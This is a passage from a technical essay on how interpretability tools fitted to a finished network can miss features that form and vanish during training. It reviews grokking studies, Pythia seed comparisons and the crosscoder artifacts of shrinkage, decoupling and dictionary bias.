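Restricted loss avoids the problem of features that rotate, leaving only the selection bias. A frequency describes how the output varies with the input numbers, whatever direction in activation space carries it. If the hidden representation of frequency 14 rotates and the later layers adjust to match, restricted loss stays the same.

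How badly this could mislead becomes clear when we compare runs. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed from the main one only in their random seed:

| Run | Key frequencies | Final test loss, in millionths |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 0.24 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 0.21 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 0.21 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 0.21 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 0.23 |

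The main run and seed 1 share no frequencies, so a restricted loss built from the main run's frequencies would discard every frequency that seed 1 uses. Removing those frequencies raised seed 1's loss to 6.5, worse than the 4.7 a network gets by giving every answer equal probability. A network that adds perfectly could therefore look untrained only because the basis came from a different run. The same would happen within a run if the network added with one set of frequencies and later switched to another.

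A complete switch would be easy to notice, because test loss would be low while restricted loss was still high. A half-built circuit on abandoned frequencies would be much harder to detect, because memorization would keep test loss high and restricted loss would not measure the circuit at all.

Excluded loss partly corrects for this. Its fall during the first phase shows that something outside the final five frequencies had learned the training pairs, and its later rise shows that the network came to depend on those five. So it detects a temporary solution that the final basis has no entry for. But it combines everything outside the final basis into one number. A memorized pair is an isolated spike in the table of sums, and building a spike takes many waves, so memorization should be spread over all the frequencies. A half-built circuit at frequency 20 would also lower excluded loss, so we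 can't distinguish it from memorization using excluded loss alone.

In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues describe a version that needs no knowledge of the finished network. It removes each of the 56 frequencies in turn and takes the largest resulting loss. An early circuit that relied heavily on one frequency that was later abandoned would cause an early rise in this loss. They report that the curves look broadly similar to the published ones, but don't show them. This is some evidence that their runs had no strong circuit that later disappeared. A circuit spread thinly over several frequencies could still go undetected, because removing any one of them would raise the loss only a little.

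The Gini coefficient also covers all the frequencies. By epoch 9,400, the network was well on its way according to restricted loss, but the Gini coefficient showed that its weights were still far from their sparse final pattern. Both measures are correct, because the mechanism formed before training cleared away the rest. However, the Gini coefficient measures how concentrated the frequencies are, not which ones dominate, so it may not change when the network switches from one set of five to another.

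Such measures also don't seem to rise simply because training continues. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) confirms that a network learning modular addition keeps developing during the plateau. In a network learning about the energy of a grid of magnetic spins, however, the corresponding measures stayed roughly flat until the plateau ended, so hidden progress depends on the task.

Even for the finished network, a short list of key frequencies can be incomplete. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that in modular subtraction, some frequencies outside the key set mattered, and restricted loss was much worse than full loss. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures of grokking that don't require first working out a mechanism, but notes that they are harder to interpret.

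### Following every frequency from the start

*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tracked networks learning to add modulo 59, a task with 29 possible frequencies. At each step, it measured every frequency's signal, the squared size of its component in the embedding. A random embedding contains all 29 at roughly similar strength. By the end of training, three to five remained and the others had shrunk almost to zero.

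To find out what predicts which frequencies survive, the researchers trained each of ten starting embeddings 50 times, varying the rest of the network and the data split. Frequencies with stronger initial signals survived more often (a correlation of 0.85). The researchers then changed the initial strength of a single frequency. It survived nearly every time when they made it much stronger than the rest, and rarely when they made it much weaker. This experiment is better evidence than the correlation because it rules out most other differences between frequencies as explanations.

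Weight decay shrank every frequency's signal in the first few steps, and the frequencies whose signals shrank least were more likely to survive. A classifier that used both the initial signal and this early change separated survivors from losers with 83.8% accuracy. But if only three to five of 29 frequencies survive, a rule that always predicts a frequency won't survive is right 83% to 90% of the time. Unless Ding and colleagues balanced the two groups first, the classifier adds little to the other results.

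Networks can reach very low loss with different numbers of frequencies, and the initial embedding influences that number without fully determining it. When the initial embedding contained only the strongest eventual winner, other frequencies grew from zero and the network ended up with four. When it contained the two strongest, the network solved the task with just those two and reached a loss of about one ten-millionth. When it contained two frequencies chosen at random, the network had difficulty and ended up with at least three.

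For one of these runs, a final basis would contain three to five frequencies and show when each grew. The full basis also includes the 24 or more that didn't last. A researcher needs those to see that the frequencies that did last tended to start ahead of the others.

Most of the losing frequencies, though, were there only because random numbers contain a little of every frequency, and weight decay removed them. The network never learned them, so a final basis that omits them misses candidates, which is less serious than missing something the network once used.

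He, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied Pythia's readouts, give better evidence of growth followed by loss in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained two-layer networks with 512 neurons to add modulo 23, which gives 11 frequencies, and examined individual neurons. A neuron's weights start with all 11 frequencies and end with one.

The theory explains which frequency comes to dominate a neuron, at least when the initial weights are small. Each frequency in a neuron has an input wave with phase φ and an output wave with phase ψ. The mismatch between them is D = 2φ − ψ, and the frequency's growth rate depends on cos D. A frequency with no mismatch grows fastest, and one with a mismatch of 90 degrees hardly grows at first. Training steadily reduces the mismatch, so every frequency eventually speeds up. The frequencies don't affect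 one another at this stage, and the one that starts large and with little mismatch comes to dominate.

In the grokking experiment, all the frequencies in a neuron grew during memorization, and weight decay later removed all but the dominant one. Whether a final basis misses the removed frequencies depends on whether it describes a single neuron or the whole network. In the runs on the complete set of sums, the 512 neurons together kept all 11 frequencies, so a list for the whole network would be complete, but a list for a single neuron would omit ten.

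The network also memorized training pairs in stages, first learning those that appeared in both orders, such as 3 + 7 and 7 + 3. Meanwhile, its accuracy on training pairs that appeared in only one order fell to zero, and it learned those later. No final set of frequencies would reveal this sequence, and excluded loss would show only a falling curve.

Later work also finds that random initialization and weight decay together affect which frequencies survive. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) derives a single survival threshold from weight decay, and competition and random initial differences determine which frequencies cross it. When Ding and colleagues trained networks without weight decay, all 29 frequencies survived and the networks failed to generalize.

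Chance matters less when some frequencies are stronger in the data. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) represents the numbers with three waves of sizes 10, 5 and 2.5 added together, and the network learns them in that order. The training method matters too. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), changing the learning rule made the network spread its dependence over more frequencies.

### When two algorithms share the same frequencies

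Knowing all the frequencies doesn't always identify the method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that some networks use the method described above, which they call the Clock, while others use a method they call the Pizza. Small changes in a network's width or in how strongly it uses attention can change which method it uses.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out the Pizza's steps. The network averages the two points on the circle. The average points halfway between them, and its length, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, depends on how far apart they are. Neurons then double the angle, which gives each answer the score

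|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Clock's score is the second factor alone. Restricted loss keeps only the part of the Pizza's score that varies with a + b, so it replaces the first factor with its average, 2/π or about 0.64. The result is a Clock with smaller scores. If a network changed from Pizza to Clock on the same frequencies, restricted loss would therefore show little more than a change of scale.

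*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two methods are versions of one more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining several pieces of partial information about it. If that is right, switching between the methods changes only the details of the algorithm. Whether two routes count as different therefore depends on the level of description, which a researcher has to choose before comparing them.

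Equal performance doesn't show that networks work the same way. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks trained to report whether they had seen an odd or even number of ones. All were 100% accurate. The smallest group of units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These counts depend on a cutoff for how reliably a group must carry the answer, so small differences in strength can change them, but the networks are clearly not copies of one another.

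### Circuits that keep their algorithm while the heads change

Language models have no equivalent to the list of 56 frequencies, but researchers can search each checkpoint for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is enough to perform a task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One of their four tasks was to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

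They also scored the attention heads in these circuits for functions known from earlier research. Name-mover heads, for example, copy the correct name to the output. In models of different sizes, these heads appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens (roughly steps 1,000 to 3,800), at about the time the models learned the task.

Individual heads later lost their functions while the models continued to perform well. The heads that find the next item in a sequence, such as Friday after Thursday, grew weaker as a group, yet the models stayed just as good at a task that uses them. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the algorithm stays the same while the heads that carry it out change. The set of components in a circuit tended to settle, but sometimes changed considerably even late in training.

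Tracking only the heads found at the final checkpoint would misdate an ability like this. If head A copied names at step 5,000 and head B does so at the end, a researcher who follows only head B would date the ability to when B took over. Searching for the circuit again at each checkpoint avoids this error, but some hindsight bias remains because the list of head functions came from studies of finished models.

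Some of the turnover among components may come from the circuit search itself. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work by Méloux and co-authors, who found that the technique Tigges and colleagues used can return substantially different circuits when repeated on the same data.

The route varied within a run, with different heads carrying out the computation at different times. The study has only one run per model size, so it can't show whether separate runs end in equivalent states. Models of different sizes reached similar scores with similar types of head, which is a closer match than equal loss alone but much looser than identical circuits.

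### Runs that differ only by seed

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide the repeated runs. They trained five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each, so there are now ten runs per size. The seed determines the initial weights and how the training text is divided into batches.

The runs were very consistent. Scores on standard tests began to improve around step 1,000 in all of them. Probes trained at each checkpoint for seven linguistic tasks, including parts of speech and sentiment, improved rapidly until about step 10,000 and then mostly levelled off. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both with 410 million parameters and sudden spikes in loss.

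However, seeds with similar scores gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the seeds' multiple-choice answers using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If chance agreement is 25%, a κ of 0.5 means that two finished models give the same answer to about 63% of questions, even though their accuracy is roughly equal.

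They also compared each model's answers with its own final answers. Like any measure of similarity to the final model, this one has to end at 1. It rose as expected, reaching about 0.5 by step 1,000, staying flat until step 10,000, and then rising again. That curve alone doesn't show that the seeds became more similar to each other and then less similar. At step 1,000, a model agreed more with another seed at the same step than with its own final version.

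Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar pattern in the probabilities that models assign to the next token. Models trained from different seeds started out alike, converged sharply, diverged sharply and then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, while smaller ones never did. Agreement was stronger for common words and function words such as "the" than for rare words and content words, so part of the apparent equivalence between seeds comes from the easiest and most frequent predictions.

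The internal evidence suggests that different training runs are similar at a coarse level. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how a small model's attention heads relate to different kinds of token over training, and repeated this for several seeds. The large-scale structure was much the same across seeds, though the stage boundaries shifted slightly, and the largest differences appeared after the patterns had begun to separate. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the features learned by two seeds match once a rotation lines up their activations. Its evidence comes from a toy transformer and Pythia-70M, so the claim may not hold for larger models.

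The probe results in PolyPythias show that models trained with different seeds hold similar amounts of information at similar times, and that their probe directions rotate by similar amounts between checkpoints. But two models could match on both measures and still represent the information differently.

### Detours

Averages over seeds can also hide runs that take a longer route. In *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a hidden Markov model to divide each training run into a sequence of discrete states. They identified "detour states", which are related to how quickly a network converges and how much training depends on the seed. Better training settings or a different architecture could remove these states.

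This is direct evidence of different routes, and it comes from modelling whole runs rather than from a tool fitted to the final checkpoint. But the states don't show what the network learned along the way, so a detour could mean that it learned something and later dropped it, or only that it spent longer in an unproductive region. The final networks may also use different mechanisms even if they reach the same performance.

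### How far does consistency between seeds answer the objection?

The consistency of the PolyPythias runs supports a reasonable reply to the worry that a final basis cannot tell different routes apart. If ten runs pass through the same stages at about the same steps, there are few different routes to tell apart, and the history of one run is a fair guide to the others.

The modular addition runs show how much this reply depends on the question. Nanda and colleagues' five seeds have similarly shaped curves, but they grok at different times and end with different frequencies. The different frequencies hardly matter to someone who wants to know how the network adds, because multiplying every input by a constant m, modulo 113, turns frequency k into frequency km, so any single frequency can stand in for any other after relabelling. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites the same result for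 a wider family of tasks, in which seeds shared the algorithm but differed in the representations it used. But the similar curves don't help predict which frequencies a network will end up with, or how many.

Consistency across runs also doesn't help recover a feature that every run forms and then drops. If all ten seeds learned the same temporary strategy, as the small regression transformers did with ridge regression, their histories would agree, but all ten final dictionaries would omit it. The peak in agreement between seeds at step 1,000 suggests that language models share an early stage that they later leave. Repeating the run helps show whether a temporary strategy was an accident of one seed, but finding a stage common to every seed requires examining the checkpoints where it existed.

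## Does fitting one dictionary to all checkpoints remove the bias?

A crosscoder learns its features from several checkpoints together, so its dictionary can include a feature that exists only at an early checkpoint. Lindsey and co-authors introduced the method in 2024 to compare layers and models. He and colleagues used it on Pythia's readout because features are numbered differently in separately trained SAEs, and the features themselves partly differ depending on the random seed. Two other groups have fitted crosscoders to language models' activations over pretraining.

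### How a crosscoder records a temporary feature

The researcher runs every checkpoint on the same text, so each token has one activation per checkpoint: x₁, x₂ and so on. The crosscoder handles each token like this:

- Encoder: f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + b)
- Decoder, for each checkpoint c: x̂_c = D_c f + b_c
- Loss: the sum over checkpoints of ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ(f₁‖d_c1‖ + f₂‖d_c2‖ + …)

The crosscoder has an encoder matrix E_c and a decoder matrix D_c for each checkpoint c. It adds the encoders' outputs to get a single code f. Column d_ci of D_c is the direction of feature i at checkpoint c, and the length of that column is the feature's decoder norm. The penalty multiplies each code entry by the decoder norm because the crosscoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the codes and lengthening the directions.

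A feature therefore keeps one number throughout training, while its direction can turn and its strength can change. To see how the decoder norm records strength, take a feature that overlaps with no others and has a code of 1 whenever it is active. If its true strength at a checkpoint is s and its decoder norm there is d, its share of the loss is

(s − d)² + λd,

which is smallest at d = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.2, every norm comes out 0.1 too low:

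| Checkpoint | Transient's strength | Transient's decoder norm | Survivor's strength | Survivor's decoder norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The transient's norm rises and falls with its true strength.

### Three checkpoints at a time

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM with about a billion parameters each. They fitted crosscoders with 16,384 features to the middle layer of two or three checkpoints at a time, using 400 million tokens of text. The main Pythia checkpoints were those after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens, or roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000.

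They wanted to know which features matter for subject–verb agreement at each checkpoint. After "The octopi", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Let

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(right verb).

A feature's indirect effect is the change in m when the feature is set to zero. If removing a feature moves m from −2 to −0.5, its effect is 1.5, so the feature was helping the model choose correctly. The relative indirect effect at a checkpoint is the absolute effect there divided by the sum of the absolute effects at all checkpoints. Effects of 1.5, 0 and 0.5 at three checkpoints become [0.75, 0.00, 0.25].

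These are some of the features that mattered most in Pythia:

| Feature | Mainly active on | 1B tokens | 4B tokens | 286B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4897 | Plurals ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 11274 | Multi-word nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3852 | "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 7489 | "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 14623 | Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

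Feature 11274 seems to be transient. It affected agreement at 4 billion tokens, less than 2% of the way through training, and had no recorded effect at the other two checkpoints. A researcher who started with the features that matter most in the finished model would miss it. A dictionary fitted to the final checkpoint might still contain it, because relative indirect effect measures how much the model uses a feature for one task, and the model could still have the feature without using it for agreement. Bayazit and colleagues also set average effects below 0.1 to zero, so their results may omit a small late effect.

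Feature 3852 seems to disappear and then return during training. A dictionary fitted to the last checkpoint could include it, but comparing only the first and last checkpoints would suggest that it had been steady throughout. Separate crosscoders fitted to pairs of checkpoints support part of this history. Between 1 and 4 billion tokens, a feature for words beginning with "man" and another for "woman" both lose most of their relative effect. But in the comparison of 4 billion with 286 billion tokens, neither word has a labelled feature among the most important ones. That list is short and includes several features that the researchers couldn't interpret, so it doesn't confirm the return or rule it out.

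The ratio also discards the sign of the effect. A feature that helped agreement at 1 billion tokens and hurt it equally at 286 billion would get the same score as one whose effect disappeared and later returned unchanged. A researcher would need the signed effects to tell these cases apart, and the decoder norm at 4 billion tokens to see whether the feature was absent or present but unused.

Calculating effects exactly would mean removing thousands of features one by one, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated them from gradients. As a check, they removed the ten most important features for each subtask individually. In Pythia, the results had a correlation of 0.945 with relative indirect effect and 0.787 with relative decoder norm. The higher correlation is mainly evidence that the gradient estimates are accurate, since both quantities measure the effect of removing a feature. A feature's strength,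 as measured by decoder norm, is only a rough guide to its importance for a task, and that correlation was only 0.710 for the earliest pair of checkpoints.

Over training, features for particular word endings gave way to features for broader grammatical classes. In BLOOM, the most important features for different languages overlapped moderately at 6 billion tokens and much more at 341 billion. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap fell slightly at 55 billion, which resembles the dip that Inaba and colleagues found with separate SAEs. Hindi shared fewer of these features with other languages, and those it did share were mostly for punctuation and brackets.

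### Thirty-two checkpoints together

Three checkpoints give only a coarse history. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, including all 20 public checkpoints from before step 10,000. They trained the crosscoders on 800 million tokens, with up to 98,304 features for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger. At every checkpoint of the smaller model, the crosscoder fitted about as well as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone. It therefore avoids the failure on early checkpoints that He and colleagues saw with an SAE trained on the final checkpoint.

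Most features followed one of two patterns. Initialization features existed in the random starting model, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then gradually decayed. Emergent features mostly began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. A dictionary fitted only to the final checkpoint would poorly describe the initialization features, which were strongest early in training.

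The directions of most features also turned by nearly a right angle around step 1,000, then changed more slowly. A tool that uses only a feature's final direction would therefore detect almost nothing before step 1,000, even if the feature was already there. The crosscoder can track the feature as its direction changes.

Ge and colleagues divide training into two phases:

- **Statistical learning.** The model mainly learns how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur. The loss falls quickly to near the lowest value that these frequencies alone allow.
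- **Feature learning.** From around step 1,000, the model forms many sparse features, and the loss falls further.

As further evidence, they estimated how much of the activation space the features occupy. A feature counts as one dimension if it has a direction to itself, and as less if it overlaps with others. The total fell and then rose, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller model. They suggest that the model compresses its initialization features to make room for new ones.

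When features formed depended on their type. Features that respond to the previous token mostly formed between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help the model continue a repeated sequence, along with features for particular contexts, mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A language model rated the complexity of 100 emergent features, and the more complex ones tended to peak later. The correlation was only 0.309, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in when features peaked.

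To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers used gradients to rank them on three kinds of task: subject–verb agreement, copying a repeated pattern, and completing a sentence with the right name, as in Tigges and colleagues' task. They averaged the rankings over all checkpoints, so the choice of which features to test didn't depend on the final model alone. Removing a few dozen of the top features disrupted performance, and keeping only a few dozen generally restored it, except on the names task, where the top features didn't recover the original performance.

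In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared first during training. Three other features were then the most important at different times, one for compound subjects and phrases like "near the desk" and two for the ends of such phrases. A dictionary fitted only to the final checkpoint would probably emphasize whichever feature was strongest at the end. Ge and colleagues used the crosscoder to see that the model had relied on different features during training.

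### Shared features that look temporary

A decoder norm of zero doesn't guarantee that a feature is absent. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways the sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look unique to one model. The paper compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, but the same problems can occur with two checkpoints.

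The first is complete shrinkage. In the worked example, the surviving feature has a strength of 0.05 at checkpoint 1, but the penalty reduces its decoder norm to zero. Its contribution becomes part of the reconstruction error, and the feature appears to form later than it did.

The second is latent decoupling. Suppose two checkpoints have the same feature at strength 1. The crosscoder can represent it with one entry whose decoder norm is 1 at both checkpoints. It can also use two entries that are active on the same inputs, one with a norm of 1 at the first checkpoint and 0 at the second, and the other with the reverse. If each active entry has a code of 1, the penalty is 2λ either way. The second solution makes a lasting feature look as though a different one replaced it. More generally, several other features together can reconstruct the concept at one of the checkpoints.

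To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues use a method they call latent scaling. For each feature that seems unique to the chat model, with code f and chat direction d, they find the multiple β that makes βfd best fit the base model's activations, then divide it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model's activations. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. To find out which problem occurred, they repeat the calculation separately on the reconstruction and the error. They attribute the problem to shrinkage if the missing feature is in the error and to decoupling if it is in the reconstruction.

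Most of the 3,176 features in the standard crosscoder that seemed to belong only to the chat model failed this test. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of feature activations. For each batch of text, it keeps the strongest activations and sets the rest to zero. Without a penalty on decoder norms, training no longer directly pushes a weak norm to zero. Using two entries for one concept also counts twice toward the limit, which discourages decoupling. Nearly all of the apparently chat-specific features in this crosscoder passed the test.

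They checked the result by adding chat features to the base model's activations and running the rest of the chat model on them. Over the first nine tokens of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features with the most chat-specific norms closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's normal output, and the other half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the half ranked as more chat-specific did no better than the other half. When they ranked its features by latent scaling instead, the standard crosscoder did almost as well as the BatchTopK version, so researchers can check an existing crosscoder without training a new one.

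This matters for the Pythia results because Bayazit and colleagues used the standard penalty. Relative indirect effect doesn't avoid the problem, since a feature can affect the output at a checkpoint only through its decoder direction there. If the crosscoder shrank or decoupled feature 11274 at the last checkpoint, the feature's effect there would also be zero. The same crosscoder has another feature, 15323, for plural nouns in technical writing, with scores of [0.00, 0.00, 1.00]. It may be new, or it may represent part of what 11274 represented earlier. Bayazit and colleagues have released their crosscoders, so others could test this.

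Latent scaling would need a small change for use over pretraining. It assumes that a feature has the same direction in both models, which is reasonable for a base and a chat model. But directions turn by nearly 90 degrees across step 1,000, so a feature present both before and after would fail to fit the other checkpoint and would look unique to one of them. A researcher should therefore fit a new direction as well as a new scale at each checkpoint.

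Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for strong activations, which should reduce shrinkage of strong features. But the penalty still applies to each checkpoint separately, so it costs no more to pass a concept from one entry to another partway through training. They found several features for long stretches of repeated text, each present during a different period, with abrupt beginnings and endings. After step 2,000, almost exactly one of them was active at each checkpoint, which suggests a single lasting concept. The number of entries depended on the size of the dictionary:

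| Features in the dictionary | Entries for the concept |
|---|---|
| 6,144 | 3 |
| 12,288 | 4 |
| 24,576 | 6 |
| 49,152 | 7 |
| 98,304 | 8 |

Anyone counting disappearances in the largest dictionary would find at least seven for a concept that the model apparently never lost. Ge and colleagues say that such splitting is rare and mostly affects features that are active very often. They attribute it to small changes in the inputs that activate the feature. If so, each entry records a real change. The number of entries still can't be a count of stages in the model, because the model's training is the same in every row.

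Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate how much two models share. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares ordinary language models with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. It concludes that the standard objective leads to this mistake when the two models' activations are very different. Some of the supposedly shared features pointed in exactly opposite directions in the two models. Early and late checkpoints also have very different activations, so a crosscoder may match early features with late ones that have little in common with them.

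One remedy is to reserve some features for what the models share. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses this as a comparison method, requiring 10% of the features to have the same direction in both models and giving them a lower sparsity penalty. These features represent the obvious similarities, which leaves the other 90% free to represent differences. For pretraining, this seems suitable only for later checkpoints, because a feature that changes direction at step 1,000 can't have the same direction in every checkpoint.

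### How hindsight gets back in

Even a crosscoder without these artefacts would have some bias toward features that last. One reason is the size of the dictionary, which forces the crosscoder to choose what to include. In the worked example, adding an entry for a feature of strength s lowers the loss by (s − λ/2)² each time the feature is active at a checkpoint where it exists. The total benefit is therefore proportional to

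(number of checkpoints with the feature) × (how often it is active) × (s − λ/2)².

Unlike a dictionary fitted to the final checkpoint, a crosscoder can include transient features, but it leaves out the rare and brief ones first. If two features are equally strong, one that exists at only two of 32 checkpoints has to be active 16 times as often at those checkpoints to be as useful to the crosscoder as one that exists at all 32.

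Ge and colleagues found that most emergent features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints and took this as evidence that language models robustly retain what they learn. A feature that formed at step 1,000 and never disappeared would be present at 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%, so the typical emergent feature survived for most of the remaining training. But the crosscoder is also more likely to find features that last, which could raise that share. A larger dictionary could count more short-lived features, both because it would have room for more of them and because it would split more of the lasting ones.

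The same preference makes features that exist only in the first phase harder to find. A feature that existed from step 64 to step 512 would appear at only four of the 32 checkpoints. The two-phase account may still be right, because the evidence from token frequencies doesn't depend on the crosscoder. But the scarcity of new features before step 1,000 is weaker evidence for it.

Checkpoints with larger activations also count more in the loss, because it adds up squared errors. Without rescaling, a checkpoint with activations twice as large counts four times as much. If activations grow during training, the crosscoder will use most of its capacity on late checkpoints. He et al. avoided this by putting every checkpoint's activations on the same scale.

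The spacing of the checkpoints has a similar effect. Ge and colleagues took 20 of their 32 checkpoints from the first 7% of training, so 62.5% of the error terms come from that period. If they had spaced the checkpoints evenly, only three would have come from that period.

A poor fit at a checkpoint is a warning that the crosscoder may have neglected it, though a good fit doesn't show which features the crosscoder has found. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions, prediction loss rose by 0.03 at 1 billion training tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. They point out that the early model's loss was already high, which left it less room to rise. Still, there is no sign here that the crosscoder neglected the early checkpoints in favour of the last one.

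### One firing pattern for the whole run

The encoder adds up contributions from all checkpoints to produce one shared code for each token, so the code used to describe a token at step 1,000 depends partly on how the finished model processes that token.

In the "firm" example, an early model might have one direction for every sense of the word, while the final model has separate directions for firm mattresses and brokerage firms. The crosscoder needs two features to reconstruct the final activations. It can reuse them for the early model by giving both the same early direction. This reconstructs the early activations perfectly, incurs no more penalty than a single broad feature and uses one fewer dictionary entry. But the two senses now appear to have been separate features from the start, and the dictionary omits the broad feature that the early model actually had.

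There are two ways to check for this. If two features have nearly parallel directions at an early checkpoint but not at later ones, the early model may not have distinguished them. A researcher can also train a probe on the early checkpoint alone to predict when a feature is active. Ge and colleagues ran such probes on a crosscoder with 6,144 features. The correlation between a feature's probe error and its decoder norm across checkpoints averaged −0.867, so when a feature had a high norm at a checkpoint, a probe could usually read it from that checkpoint's activations. Many cases like "firm" would have weakened this correlation. The result is reassuring for most features, but the test used their smallest dictionary, and larger ones tend to draw finer distinctions that an early model is less likely to have.

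The shared code also makes it hard to tell whether a feature changed or a new one replaced it. If an English feature gradually becomes active on French and Spanish too, no single firing pattern fits the whole history. The crosscoder will probably show an English feature fading while a multilingual one grows, but it would show the same thing if the English feature had died out and the multilingual one had formed independently. Bayazit and colleagues describe BLOOM's single-language features as merging into multilingual ones, but the crosscoder can't establish that they merged. Minder and colleagues say their method similarly can't distinguish new features from old ones whose firing patterns have shifted.

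The same uncertainty applies to the features that appeared one after another in the agreement task. Two of them were active at the ends of phrases, and the later one was more accurate. The model may have replaced one with the other, or it may have refined a single feature until the crosscoder used a second entry for it.

### Choosing tasks and checkpoints

Bayazit and colleagues chose subject–verb agreement, which Pythia could do with over 90% accuracy after 4 billion tokens. Their tables are therefore much more likely to include features that support a skill the final model has than features for something it gave up. The task can still reveal a failed strategy if the strategy affects the choice of verb. For example, He and colleagues recorded a below-chance score for Pythia-1B on relative clauses at step 512, which may mean that the model matched the verb to the nearest noun. A feature behind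 that mistake would have a negative effect on agreement. Bayazit and colleagues examined the most negative features as well as the most positive, so their method is more likely to find such a feature than one that looks only for causes of success. It would still miss an early habit that has no effect on agreement.

They also list the choice of checkpoints as a limitation. They picked moments when accuracy or activations changed noticeably, and always included the end of training. The Pythia triplet has no checkpoint between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, a gap that covers more than 98% of training. A feature that formed at step 10,000 and disappeared by step 100,000 would be absent from all three. Even with 32 checkpoints, Ge and colleagues have gaps of about 14,000 steps late in training. He and colleagues' experiment on leaving out the first steps showed that even a small omission can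 matter a great deal.

The simplest improvement is to include more checkpoints, but GPU time limits how many. For models with a billion parameters, Bayazit and colleagues needed about six hours on one A100 GPU for a pair of checkpoints and twelve for a triplet. At the triplet's rate of four hours per checkpoint, 32 checkpoints would take about 130 hours. A research group could manage that, but training on all 154 public Pythia checkpoints would take over 600 hours for one layer and one random seed.

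Memory also limits the crosscoder, which has an encoder and a decoder for every checkpoint and needs them all at once to compute the shared code. Ge and colleagues' largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M has 98,304 features, 768 dimensions and 32 checkpoints, or about 4.8 billion weights, 30 times as many as the model itself. They had to divide the checkpoints among several processors. Separate SAEs would have as many weights in total, but a researcher could train them one at a time and add another checkpoint later without refitting the rest.

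## Does matching separate dictionaries across checkpoints remove the bias?

A crosscoder gives each feature a single firing pattern for the whole of training. Fitting a separate SAE to each checkpoint avoids this, but the researcher then has to match each dictionary's features to those in the next, and any mistake in the matching introduces an error into the account of how the features developed.

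Researchers usually match features by direction or by firing pattern. Matching by direction needs no text, but it misses any feature whose direction changes too much between checkpoints, as happens to most of Pythia's features around step 1,000. To match by firing pattern, researchers run the same text through both checkpoints and look for features active on the same tokens. This method can match a feature whose direction has changed, but not one whose meaning has changed.

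### Life histories in Pythia

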